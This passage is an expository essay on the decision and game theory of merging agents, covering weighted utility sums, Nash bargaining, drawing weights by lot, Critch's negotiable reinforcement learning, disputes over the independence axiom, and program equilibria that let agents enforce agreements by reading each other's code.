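Two papers on reinforcement learning, a method for training machines by reward, apply the theorem to mergers. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) suggests that two players who build a machine together could bargain over the weights in its utility function. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves that if the players share beliefs, the machine's policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises the expected value of some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The result doesn't generally hold when their beliefs differ.

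None of this determines the weights. In the proof, *w* and *v* are the values that the successor places on each agent's best outcome. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the units of the agents' utility scales are arbitrary, so we could build the weights into those scales and write the result as a plain sum. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* adds conditions under which a social planner must give everyone equal weight. But A and B are bargaining for themselves, and a stronger agent has no obvious reason to accept an impartial planner's conditions.

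### The weights implied by the Nash solution

If the agents have already agreed on an outcome, they can work backwards to the weights. Nash's uniqueness proof already contains most of the calculation: once the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the solution is (1, 1), no feasible point has utilities that add up to more than 2. Getting to that scale means dividing each agent's gain by what it gains at the solution. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the utilities at the Nash solution in the original units, then the solution maximises

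(*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*n*₁ − *d*₁) + (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*n*₂ − *d*₂)

Each agent's weight is therefore 1 divided by its gain at the Nash solution.

Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 in Nash's barter example, so their weights are 1/12 and 1/5, and their weighted gains sum to 1 + 1 = 2. If Bill kept the ball instead, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, and the weighted sum would be only about 1.97. One unit of Jack's utility counts 2.4 times as much as one of Bill's, but this doesn't mean the rule favours Jack. If we multiplied all of Jack's utilities by ten, his gain would be 50 and his weight 1/50, and the men would still exchange the same objects.

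Treutlein uses an example with a smooth frontier, adapted from one by Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either agent spends on Alice's goals adds 1 to her utility. Bob's goals have diminishing returns. If Alice spends *x* units on them, she adds √(2*x*) to his utility, and the same formula applies separately to Bob's spending. Without a deal, each spends everything on their own goals, which gives Alice 10 and Bob about 3.16. In the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, which gives Alice about 11.31 and Bob 3.84. Alice gains 1.31 and Bob gains 0.68, so Bob's weight is about 1.9 times Alice's.

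Alice and Bob could also stay separate and each maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, as in Dai's proposal for minds that can't merge. Treutlein proves that in problems like this one, with smooth frontiers and separate contributions, they must use the same weights to reach an efficient outcome. For example, suppose Alice weights their utilities equally, but Bob gives his own utility three times the weight of hers. Alice then spends 0.5 on Bob's goals and Bob spends 4.5 on them, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 4. If both instead give Bob's utility twice the weight of Alice's, each spends 2 on Bob's goals. Bob still gets 4, but Alice gets 11.

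We need to know the Nash solution before we can calculate its weights, so the formula doesn't help the agents find it. One alternative is to divide each agent's utility by a measure of how much it varies across the possible outcomes, so that everyone has the same influence, and then add the results. Treutlein objects that this can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a deal. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to give player 2 a gain of 3, but player 2 has nothing useful to offer in return. Both players' utilities vary equally across the four possible outcomes, so they get the same weight. The sum is then largest if player 1 makes the sacrifice, even though player 1 would do better to refuse the compromise. Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the outcome first and deriving the weights from it.

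This order also means that merging doesn't remove the problem of threats. The Nash weights depend on what each agent gains over the disagreement point, so an agent that can change that point by threatening the other can also change what the successor does.

### Weights equal to strength

The 60–40 values handshake could mean that the successor makes the two products in a 60–40 mix, or that it maximises a sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In the war example, the 60–40 mix gives A 0.6 of the stock and B 0.4. Both agents prefer this split to war, and it is the weighted Nash solution discussed earlier.

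The second version gives A everything. If A gets the share *x* and B gets 1 − *x*, the weighted sum is 0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*), or 0.4 + 0.2*x*, which is largest when *x* is 1. B would get nothing from the merger and expects 0.32 from war, so it refuses. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would also give A everything, because each piece of raw material would still add more to the sum if it went to A.

The Nash weights do not solve this problem. A and B each gain 0.1 at the Nash solution, so their weights are equal, and every division of the whole stock has the same weighted sum. The successor would be indifferent between giving A 0.58, as the agents intended, and giving A nothing. A and B would have to add a rule for breaking ties or write the division into the successor. They could also draw lots over the weights, though it is less clear what kind of agent that would create.

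The successor could have a utility function for which a 60–40 mix is best, such as *a*^0.6 × *b*^0.4, where *a* and *b* are A's and B's shares of the stock, but it would then make some choices that both agents think are worse than the alternative. Suppose it must choose between giving each agent a tenth of the stock and tossing a coin for all of it. A tenth each has a value of 0.1, while the coin toss has a value of 0, because one of the shares will be zero whoever wins. The successor would choose a tenth each, although both agents would much rather have an even chance of getting everything. This violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition. A successor with any utility function other than a weighted sum of the agents' utilities must violate the condition somewhere if it can face enough different lotteries.

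Whether the agents' shares match their weights depends on their utility functions. If each agent's utility were the logarithm of its share, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give A exactly 0.6 of the stock. But such agents would also consider any risk of getting nothing infinitely bad. If each agent's utility were the square root of its share, the same weights would give A about 0.69.

The result also depends on the units in which each agent measures its utility. If B measured its utility in thousandths of the stock, the 60–40 sum would give everything to B. Suppose Alice and Bob's successor gives her utility twice the weight of his because she has twice as many resources. It would then spend only 0.125 units from each agent's resources on Bob, leaving him with a utility of 1 when he could have had 3.16 on his own. Even equal weights would give him only 2. A ratio based on strength has no definite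 meaning until the agents fix the units of their utilities, and even then it may leave one of them worse off than if they had not merged.

With resources X and Y, the weights often make no difference. The successor uses X for A unless B's weight is more than three times A's, and it uses Y for B unless A's weight is more than three times B's. Any ratio of weights between 1/3 and 3 therefore gives each agent a utility of 3. To compare this with the Nash solution, suppose that war destroys 20% of both resources and the winner gets the rest, which would be worth 3.2 to either agent.

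| A's chance of winning | A and B expect from war | Weights equal to the odds | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.92 and 1.28 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 0.7 | 2.24 and 0.96 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 0.8 | 2.56 and 0.64 | 4 and 0 | 3.17 and 2.48 |

If the weights are the odds of winning, A gets no benefit from its greater strength until its chance of winning reaches 0.75. Beyond that, A gets everything, and B would rather fight. Under the Nash solution, when A's chance of winning is 0.8, its extra strength brings it a little more, and B still does much better than it would in a war. The Nash weights are then 3 to 1, exactly the ratio at which the successor is indifferent about who gets Y, so the agents would again need to tell it how much of Y to use for each of them.

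### Fixing the weights before the uncertainty resolves

Agents will often have to decide how to bargain before they know what they will be dividing. Suppose a fair coin will determine which agent can gain more. If it lands heads, agent 1 can gain up to 10 and agent 2 up to 1, and the frontier is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 1). If it lands tails, their positions are reversed. In either case, both get 0 if they fail to agree.

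If they wait for the coin to land and then use the Nash solution, each gets half of the most it could gain. Heads gives agent 1 a gain of 5 and agent 2 a gain of 0.5, and tails reverses these gains, so before the toss each has an expected gain of 2.75. If they instead agree in advance to maximise the plain sum of their utilities, the agent with the large opportunity gets 10 and the other gets nothing, so each has an expected gain of 5.

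Waiting is inefficient because the implied weights depend on the coin flip. After heads, the Nash solution gives a unit of agent 2's utility ten times the weight of a unit of agent 1's, and after tails it does the reverse. Agent 2 could give up its 0.5 after heads and let agent 1 gain another 5, if agent 1 promised to do the same after tails.

Armstrong illustrated this with two players who are dividing a few euros when one of them is also offered an aircraft carrier. If they don't yet know who will get the offer, both do best by agreeing that whoever gets it can keep the ship. He also gave a general proof. Suppose the agents maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with the same positive weights in every game they might face. If another plan gave both of them a higher expected utility, its weighted sum would be larger on average, and so larger in at least one game. This is impossible,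 because the agents already maximise the sum in each game. Conversely, if a plan is efficient before the agents know which game they will play, then there is a single set of weights for which it maximises the weighted sum in every game.

The same reasoning applies to a series of games, as long as the result of one doesn't affect the value of another. If the first game is about a left shoe and the second is about the matching right shoe, the agents should treat them as one game about a pair.

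Myerson (1981) had already proved a closely related result in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. He considers rules that select an outcome from any convex feasible set and satisfy a linearity condition, which means that a group gets the same expected utilities whether it applies the rule before or after an uncertainty resolves. He proves that any efficient rule with this property must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) uses Harsanyi's theorem to reach a similar conclusion, that the same weights apply in every state of the world and under every policy the agent might follow.

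Armstrong's result supports settling early, but it isn't an argument against Nash's rule. If the agents apply the Nash solution to the whole gamble before the toss, each also gets 5. A successor would choose this outcome for any ratio of weights between 1:10 and 10:1. In other problems the exact ratio matters a lot, and Armstrong accepts that the agents have to bargain over it. They do this only once, so they can't rely on later games to resolve the difficulty.

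An early agreement must also hold after the coin toss. If the coin lands heads, agent 2 gets nothing under the fixed weights but could get 0.5 by bargaining again. Under an ordinary treaty, agent 2 therefore has a reason to demand new terms as soon as it loses. If the agents merge before the toss, the successor controls both agents' resources and has no reason to renegotiate.

Even when the agents can merge, one of them may prefer to wait. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed. Heads lets the agents divide 20 units of utility however they like, while tails gives 4 units to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2. If they use the Nash solution after the toss, each gets 10 units after heads, so the gamble is worth 7 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2. If they use it before the toss, agent 1's possible 4 units count as part of what they are dividing. The gamble is then worth 6 to each, and agent 1 has to accept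 only 8 of the 20 units after heads. Both arrangements are efficient and correspond to equal weights, but agent 2 prefers to merge before the toss and agent 1 prefers to wait until after it.

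## Whether a merged agent still maximises expected utility

A and B are expected utility maximisers, meaning that each always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities is one too. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives two cases in which two expected utility maximisers would refuse to merge into a third but might agree to merge into something else. These are counterexamples to the seemingly natural idea, which Dai had recently proposed himself, that two such agents would build another like themselves.

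### Two mergers that the agents would refuse

In the first example, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe is its own product, and 0 otherwise. No division of the universe satisfies them both. They could also both get 0, for instance by fighting a devastating war or by converting half of the universe each, and both would like to avoid this.

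Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI could merge into a successor with all their resources, which would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, or a 94% chance of reaching the staple goal. If the successor maximises the sum of the two utilities, it will make paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this and will refuse to merge. Changing the weights doesn't help. If the staple goal gets about 1% more weight, the successor is indifferent. With any more than that, it makes staples and the paperclip AI refuses.

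A fair coin toss would give the paperclip AI a 47.5% chance of success and the staple AI a 47% chance. Dai says each AI should insist on close to 50%, which assumes that they are about equally strong. If war would give the paperclip AI a 40% chance of reaching its goal and the staple AI a 30% chance, both would accept any draw that selects paperclips with probability between about 42% and 68%. In the Nash solution, that probability is about 55%.

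However, the successor can never strictly prefer the coin toss. An expected utility maximiser values a toss between two goals at the average of their separate values, which can't be higher than the larger of the two. This is true of any utility function over paperclips and staples, not only weighted sums.

In the second example, the AIs differ in their beliefs. They find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ because they started with different prior probabilities. On its own, each AI would try its guess, with an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

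Now suppose they merge into a successor that averages their beliefs. If each AI gives the other's guess almost no chance, the successor gives each guess a probability of 0.45. Trying a guess is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than the 2 it would give up, so the successor tries neither. Each AI would lose 0.7 by its own estimate, so both refuse to merge.

No other way of combining the beliefs would make the successor try both guesses. It tries a guess only if it thinks that guess is at least two thirds likely to be right, and it can't consistently think this about both guesses, since at most one can be right. Each AI judges the merger by its own beliefs, and by those beliefs the successor's caution is a mistake, although an outsider might approve of it because at least one of the AIs must be wrong.

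### Drawing the weights by lot

The forum writer Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin it, fixes the first merger by having the agents toss the coin before they build the successor. The agents bargain over a probability distribution over weights. They then draw one set of weights from it and build a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities using those weights from then on. In the first example, the successor would care only about paperclips or only about staples, so it would never have to prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes.

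The same method works for A and B's stock of raw material, which weights alone couldn't divide as they wanted. The agents can use a draw to favour A with probability 0.58 and B with probability 0.42. The winner gets the whole stock, so their expected shares match the Nash solution. They bargain over these probabilities, and it doesn't matter how strongly the weights favour the winner.

A draw can also reach outcomes on a sloping straight section of the Pareto frontier. On the frontier that joins (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0), giving agent 1 slightly more than twice agent 2's weight selects (1, 0), and giving it slightly less than twice selects (0.5, 1). If the agents draw the first set of weights with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, each has an expected utility of 2/3. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which no single set of weights selects uniquely.

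Where the frontier is curved, the agents don't need a draw, because each set of weights has only one best outcome. Slepnev expects this to be the usual case for realistic agents, whose preferences are more complex than wanting as much as possible of one thing. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests slightly modifying the agents' utility functions to curve a straight frontier. The successor could then aim for a specific outcome with only a tiny loss of utility.

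Slepnev's method keeps the successor an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Before the draw, both agents prefer to merge, but afterwards the loser would rather fight than accept the result. The agents must therefore give up their resources before they know who has won. Powell found the same commitment problem when states draw lots instead of fighting.

They need to give those resources to a device that neither of them controls and that is simpler than an expected utility maximiser. The device makes the draw and then starts the successor. An expected utility maximiser would have a reason to skip the draw if it already favoured one of them, and no reason to hold it if it favoured neither. The draw must also be unpredictable to both agents, even though they can predict each other, because B would refuse to take part if it could predict that it would lose.

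### Agents with different beliefs

Drawing lots doesn't solve the problem with the safe. Suppose a coin toss decides which AI's goals and beliefs the successor will have. The successor would spend $1 on the winner's guess and $1 on something else. If the second dollar is also worth 2, this is worth 2.7 + 2 = 4.7 to the winner. Each AI has a 50% chance of winning, so the merger is worth 2.35 to it, compared with 2.7 if they stay separate.

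Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that the difficulty is general. Suppose two expected utility maximisers differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and a third agrees with them whenever they both prefer the same option. Under the theorem's conditions, the third must have exactly the same preferences as one of the first two, so the only possible compromise gives one agent everything it wants.

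*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* gives an example that helps to explain why. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from nothing. Both think the cake will look either red or green to the robot, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

If the robot agrees with every preference Alice and Bob share, it must rank plans by a weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. In this sum, a gain for Alice counts nine times as much if the cake is red as if it is green, because she thinks red is nine times as likely. A gain for Bob counts nine times as much if the cake is green. But a robot that has a single probability for red, and doesn't care about colour either, must apply the same ratio to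 both people's gains. It can do this only if Alice's weight or Bob's is zero.

The 1989 theorem assumes that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state of the world. A follow-up paper, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, drops this assumption but still finds that a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

### Weights that follow successful predictions

Alice and Bob can still build a robot that acts efficiently if they don't require it to have a single set of beliefs. The main theorem of *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Critch, describes how such a robot must behave. After each new observation, it chooses the action that maximises

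*w*₁ P₁(*o*) E₁[*u*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂ P₂(*o*) E₂[*u*₂ | *o*]

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights, and *o* is everything the robot has observed so far. P₁(*o*) is the probability agent 1 originally gave to those observations, given the robot's actions. E₁[*u*₁ | *o*] is the utility agent 1 would now expect from the action. The terms for agent 2 are defined the same way. A plan is efficient exactly when it follows this rule at every step for some pair of starting weights.

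The rule differs from an ordinary weighted sum in two ways. The robot uses each agent's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that agent, and it shifts weight towards the agent whose beliefs gave the robot's observations a higher probability. The theorem assumes that the robot can choose between plans at random before it starts, which makes the feasible set convex.

The proof combines the two agents' views in one imaginary problem. A hidden coin selects agent 1 with probability *w*₁ and agent 2 with probability *w*₂. If it selects agent 1, the world works as agent 1 believes and the robot should maximise agent 1's utility, and the same holds for agent 2. The expected utility of a plan in this problem is the weighted sum of the utilities the two agents expect from it. The efficient plans are therefore the best plans for the imaginary problem. As the robot makes observations, it updates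 its probability for each result of the coin by Bayes' rule, and these probabilities are the shifting weights. Because the coin decides both how the world works and what the robot should value, Critch compares this to the feeling that we can answer moral questions by observing the world.

Suppose that Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees a red cake. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so their weights are now in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted sums for the robot's options are:

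| The robot sees | Weights for Alice and Bob | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 and 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Green | 0.1 and 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

The robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour. In advance, each sees this as a 90% chance of getting the whole cake. That chance is worth 27, which is more than the 20 that a guaranteed half is worth.

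A robot with fixed weights can't match this. It gives the cake to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, divides it equally if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice if her weight is above 2/3. The robot is indifferent at the two thresholds, but even if it broke ties according to the colour, at least one of them would expect no more than 20.

Small disagreements may shift the weights without changing what the robot does. If Alice is 60% sure of red and Bob is 60% sure of green, seeing red raises Alice's weight only to 0.6, and the robot still divides the cake equally.

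The safe example works similarly. Suppose the successor values each AI's payoff by that AI's own beliefs, and whichever AI guesses correctly gets the contents. Trying both guesses is worth 2.7 to each AI, so with equal weights the successor tries both. Now suppose the first guess fails. The AI that made it had given failure a probability of only 0.1, while the other AI had considered failure almost certain, so the weights shift from 1:1 to about 1:10 in the other AI's favour.

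This can soon leave one agent with almost no influence. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and consider the colours of the cakes independent. If the robot sees three red cakes in a row, Alice's weight becomes 729 times Bob's. Bob agreed to the rule because he expected the weights to shift in his favour. Each of them expects their own weight to average 0.82 after the first cake. *Servant of Many Masters* observes that the arrangement works only if the parties still uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled, so Bob, like the loser of Slepnev's draw, has to be bound in advance.

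Alice and Bob must also know each other's beliefs and continue to disagree, which Aumann's theorem rules out if they started with the same prior. If Bob disagrees because he has seen something that Alice hasn't, she would do better to learn what it was, and might give up some weight in exchange. They may also have an incentive to misreport their beliefs. The merging theorem only identifies which plans are efficient, and one of these is to serve Alice and ignore Bob completely. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) is a later, peer-reviewed version of the result.

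### The dispute over the independence axiom

Dai concluded from his examples that theorists developed standard decision theory for individuals, while an AI may have to represent the beliefs and interests of a group. He therefore doubted that we should expect AIs to follow the standard theory. Later writers have disagreed about which part of the theory is wrong, if any.

The usual argument for maximising expected utility relies on four axioms about preferences between lotteries. Nash assumed two of them, completeness and transitivity, when he supposed that Mr Smith could compare any two prospects consistently. Continuity ensures that no prize is infinitely better than another. Independence means that an agent who prefers lottery X to lottery Y still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery. *On The Independence Axiom* treats the first three as relatively uncontroversial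 and compares independence to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians eventually learned to do without.

Independence conflicts with some choices that many people find reasonable, and *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* describes this as the standard objection to it. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But the second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence doesn't allow people to switch their preference.

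Merging the paperclip and staple AIs also conflicts with independence. If a successor likes paperclips at least as much as staples, independence implies that it likes paperclips at least as much as a coin toss between the two. In the example of the safe, Critch's rule satisfies independence because it ranks whole plans by a fixed weighted sum of what the agents originally expected from them. The successor instead gives up having beliefs that are separate from its values. Rejecting independence therefore answers at most Dai's first example.

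The researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom because he thinks a group can reasonably care about fairness between its members. In his example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. If these were their only options, they would choose Boston, because Bob's preference is stronger. Bob then learns he has an 80% chance of a job in California. He would like living there much better than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. Since Bob is already likely to get what he wants, they agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job.

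This violates independence, because adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference. Critics of such preferences usually argue that someone could exploit anyone who holds them. If Bob doesn't get the job, a trader could offer to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse, because they agreed on Atlanta partly because Bob might have got California, and they keep to that agreement when he doesn't.

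Some readers objected that Alice and Bob could do better by having the winner compensate the loser. Garrabrant replied that he had chosen a decision so large that they may have no efficient way to do this.

In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo used a similar example to question whether groups should try to become expected utility maximisers. His Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, so a weighted sum fails them just as it failed A and B with their stock. Even with equal weights, a tiny incentive would make the successor give everything to one of them. Ngo also objects to a random draw, because it prioritises one person indefinitely and gives the loser a strong reason to back out. He adds that a weighted sum requires the agents' true utilities, which they may lie about.

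Slepnev replies that two merging AIs should end up on the Pareto frontier, because otherwise a different merger would be better for both. Every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so they can reach it by building an expected utility maximiser. If the frontier is straight at that point, they make a random draw first. They bargain over which point to choose.

Ngo accepts this for mergers that the agents can carry out, but doubts that they will often be able to. In a marriage, each partner might be responsible for some decisions, and without constant communication these may be inconsistent. The couple could avoid this by letting one partner decide everything while taking the other's wishes into account. But the other partner would have no guarantee that their wishes would continue to be considered, and so might reasonably prefer to keep some power even if that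 is less efficient.

Slepnev could answer that AIs may be able to build a successor together while watching each other, as Dai proposed. That would deal with the problem of trust, but only if the agents have goals that they can find and combine.

### Whether weights tell the successor what to do

Every efficient merger can be described as a weighted sum, but that description isn't necessarily useful for making decisions. Keeping the same weights for every decision does help the agents avoid waste, as it did when they settled the weights before a coin toss.

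The weights are less helpful in Garrabrant's example. Suppose Boston is worth 0.5 to Bob and nothing to Alice, while Atlanta is worth 0.3 to Alice and nothing to Bob. A weighted sum favours Atlanta if Alice's weight is more than 5/3 of Bob's, and Boston if it is less. The chance of a job in California doesn't change this threshold, because it reduces the value of both cities by the same factor. We can therefore describe either decision as maximising a weighted sum, but not both decisions with the same weights. To predict what the couple will do, we have to know how they bargain, because we can only work out the weights from what they decide.

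One reader suggested counting "Atlanta after a failed job application" as a different outcome from "Atlanta". The couple could then assign the first a higher utility and satisfy independence. But if we can always make outcomes more specific, we can find a utility function to fit almost any behaviour, so calling the couple expected utility maximisers rules out very little.

Decisions that the agents didn't foresee are also a problem. With resources X and Y, every ratio of weights between 1/3 and 3 led to the same division. Now suppose that the successor discovers a resource Z, which is worth 4 to A and 2 to B. It gives Z to A if B's weight is less than twice A's, and to B if it is more. When the agents bargained over X and Y, they had no reason to care whether B's weight was equal to A's or 2.5 times as large, but A gets Z in the first case and B gets it in the second.

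Ngo suggests that agents who can't foresee all their future decisions should instead agree on procedures for making them. For example, A could divide each new resource into two parts and let B choose first, which doesn't require either agent to reveal its utilities. But such procedures can be wasteful. Suppose the agents discover Z together with another resource that, like Y, is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If A divides each resource in half, A gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and B gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If A took all of Z and B took all of the other resource, A would get 4 and B would get 3. The agents could trade their halves afterwards, but they would again have to agree on terms.

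## How prediction can enforce an agreement

Agents without a court have to enforce their own agreements. If they predict each other well, they can do this by making their behaviour depend on each other's source code, or by building a successor together while they watch each other. If two agents reason alike, each may have grounds to keep a deal with the other even if they have never met.

A first-strike advantage shows what there is to enforce. Suppose A and B agree to give A 0.58 of the stock and B 0.42, but a surprise attack would add 0.15 to the attacker's chance of winning. If both attack at once, neither has the advantage and they fight an ordinary war. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

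| | B keeps the deal | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.36, 0.44 |
| A attacks | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.48, 0.32 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so if they choose separately they will fight, although both prefer the deal.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the idea to the 1980s. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defined the solution that later work uses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own program.

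Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A player can therefore submit a program that keeps the deal if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. If A and B both submit this program, both keep the deal. If A submits anything else, B's program attacks, and the most A can get is 0.48. B would likewise drop from 0.42 to 0.32 by submitting a different program. Attacking is still the better action against any fixed action of the other agent, but if A changes its program, B's action changes too.

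A program that checks for copies of itself needs access to its own source code. It can't just contain a full copy of that code, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes two solutions. Each program can receive its own source code as an input, or its author can write it as a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code.

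Comparing texts also avoids the regress in which A predicts B by retracing B's prediction of A. B's program only compares two files, so it never has to work out what A's program will do.

Other conditional promises are less safe. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) describes two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. Similarly, if one player in a prisoner's dilemma promises to copy the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite, they can't both keep their word. If both promise to copy, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or both defecting, so the promises don't settle which they do.

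Kalai and his co-authors avoid these problems by letting a commitment depend only on the other player's commitment, not on the resulting action. Every commitment must also give a definite response to every other. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's types. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Both spouses do best by hiring flexible lawyers. The mechanism can therefore work without software, as long as each side can reliably tell how the other's representative will respond.

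### Which outcomes programs can enforce

The same construction can enforce any outcome that gives each player at least its security level. Both players submit the same program, which plays its part in the chosen outcome if the other program is a copy, and otherwise plays a strategy that holds the other player down to its security level. A player that switches to a different program therefore gets at most its security level, which is no more than the chosen outcome gives it, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

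No player gets less than their security level in equilibrium, because a player can always submit a program that ignores its input and plays the strategy that guarantees that level. Results of this kind are called folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games. Players in a program game can sustain the same range of outcomes in one round that patient players in a repeated game sustain by punishing each other in later rounds.

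The proof relies on punishments that may be random. Suppose that A gets 1 if it names the same side of a coin as B, and 0 otherwise. If neither player randomises, A can guarantee itself only 0, but B can't hold A below 1, because A's program can read B's choice and match it. If B's program tosses a fair coin, A can read the instruction but can't foresee how the coin will land, so it gets 0.5 on average. A can also guarantee itself an average of 0.5 by tossing a coin. Von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that when both players can randomise, the highest average A can guarantee itself always equals the lowest average B can hold it to.

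A and B can therefore use programs to enforce any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68. To change the division, they only have to write a different number into the programs. War is also still an equilibrium, because if B submits a program that always attacks, A can do no better than to submit the same.

The punishments don't have to be ones that an agent would choose to carry out after talks had failed. B had no reason to burn the stock at that point, but a program follows its instructions even if its owner would by then prefer something else. If B can burn most of the stock to reduce A's security level to 0.20, as in its scorched-earth plan, programs can enforce a deal that gives A 0.20. Reading each other's code therefore lets agents enforce extortionate deals as well as fair ones, and gives each one a reason to commit to its own terms first.

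### Sharing a lottery that neither side controls

Tennenholtz notes that his result covers only outcomes that the players can reach by acting or randomising independently, but in many games the best outcomes require coordination. Kalai and his co-authors give the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. If one enters alone, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. If both enter, each earns 1, and if neither does, both get nothing. The fair and efficient plan is to toss a coin and let the winner enter, so each expects 5. If each firm instead enters independently with the same probability, the most each can expect is about 2.8, because sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does.

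In a repeated game the firms could take turns, but in a single game they need a random draw that neither can rig. Suppose each firm submits a 0 or a 1 along with its program. If the two numbers match, firm 1 enters, and otherwise firm 2 does. If either firm picks its number by tossing a fair coin, each has an even chance of entering, whatever number the other submits. So when both toss coins, neither can gain by choosing its number differently. If a firm submits a program that doesn't use the draw, the other firm enters regardless, and the firm that submitted that program gets at most 1.

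Such draws are called jointly controlled lotteries. Kalai and colleagues use them to prove the full folk theorem for two players. In their version, each player's commitment specifies a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback strategy. Players may also decline to commit and play the original game instead.

The draw fails if one firm can see the other's number before it picks its own. Dai pointed out that agents who exchange programs one after the other would need a cryptographic method to prevent this. A jointly controlled lottery could also provide the unpredictable draw that Slepnev's merger needs.

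### The problem with exact copies

Tennenholtz's program defects against any program whose text differs from its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment to one program, which doesn't change how it runs, would make the other program defect. Two agents that wrote their programs separately would almost certainly fight, even if both meant to keep the deal.

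A more tolerant program bases its choice on what the other program will do, whatever that program's text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Since the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates.

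When two of these programs meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows how both can cooperate without falling into the regress. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there is a proof of P, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P is true. The proof system can itself prove this conditional, that if P is provable then P is true. Löb's theorem says that any system that can prove such a conditional can also prove P. Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length, so they need a version of the theorem that allows for that limit. Duclaux and colleagues report that two copies of DupocBot cooperate when the limit is high enough.

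A program can also run the other program to see what it does, but if both do only this, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise, the program simulates the other program's response to itself and copies that response. Each level of simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so two such programs go through about a hundred levels on average and then cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

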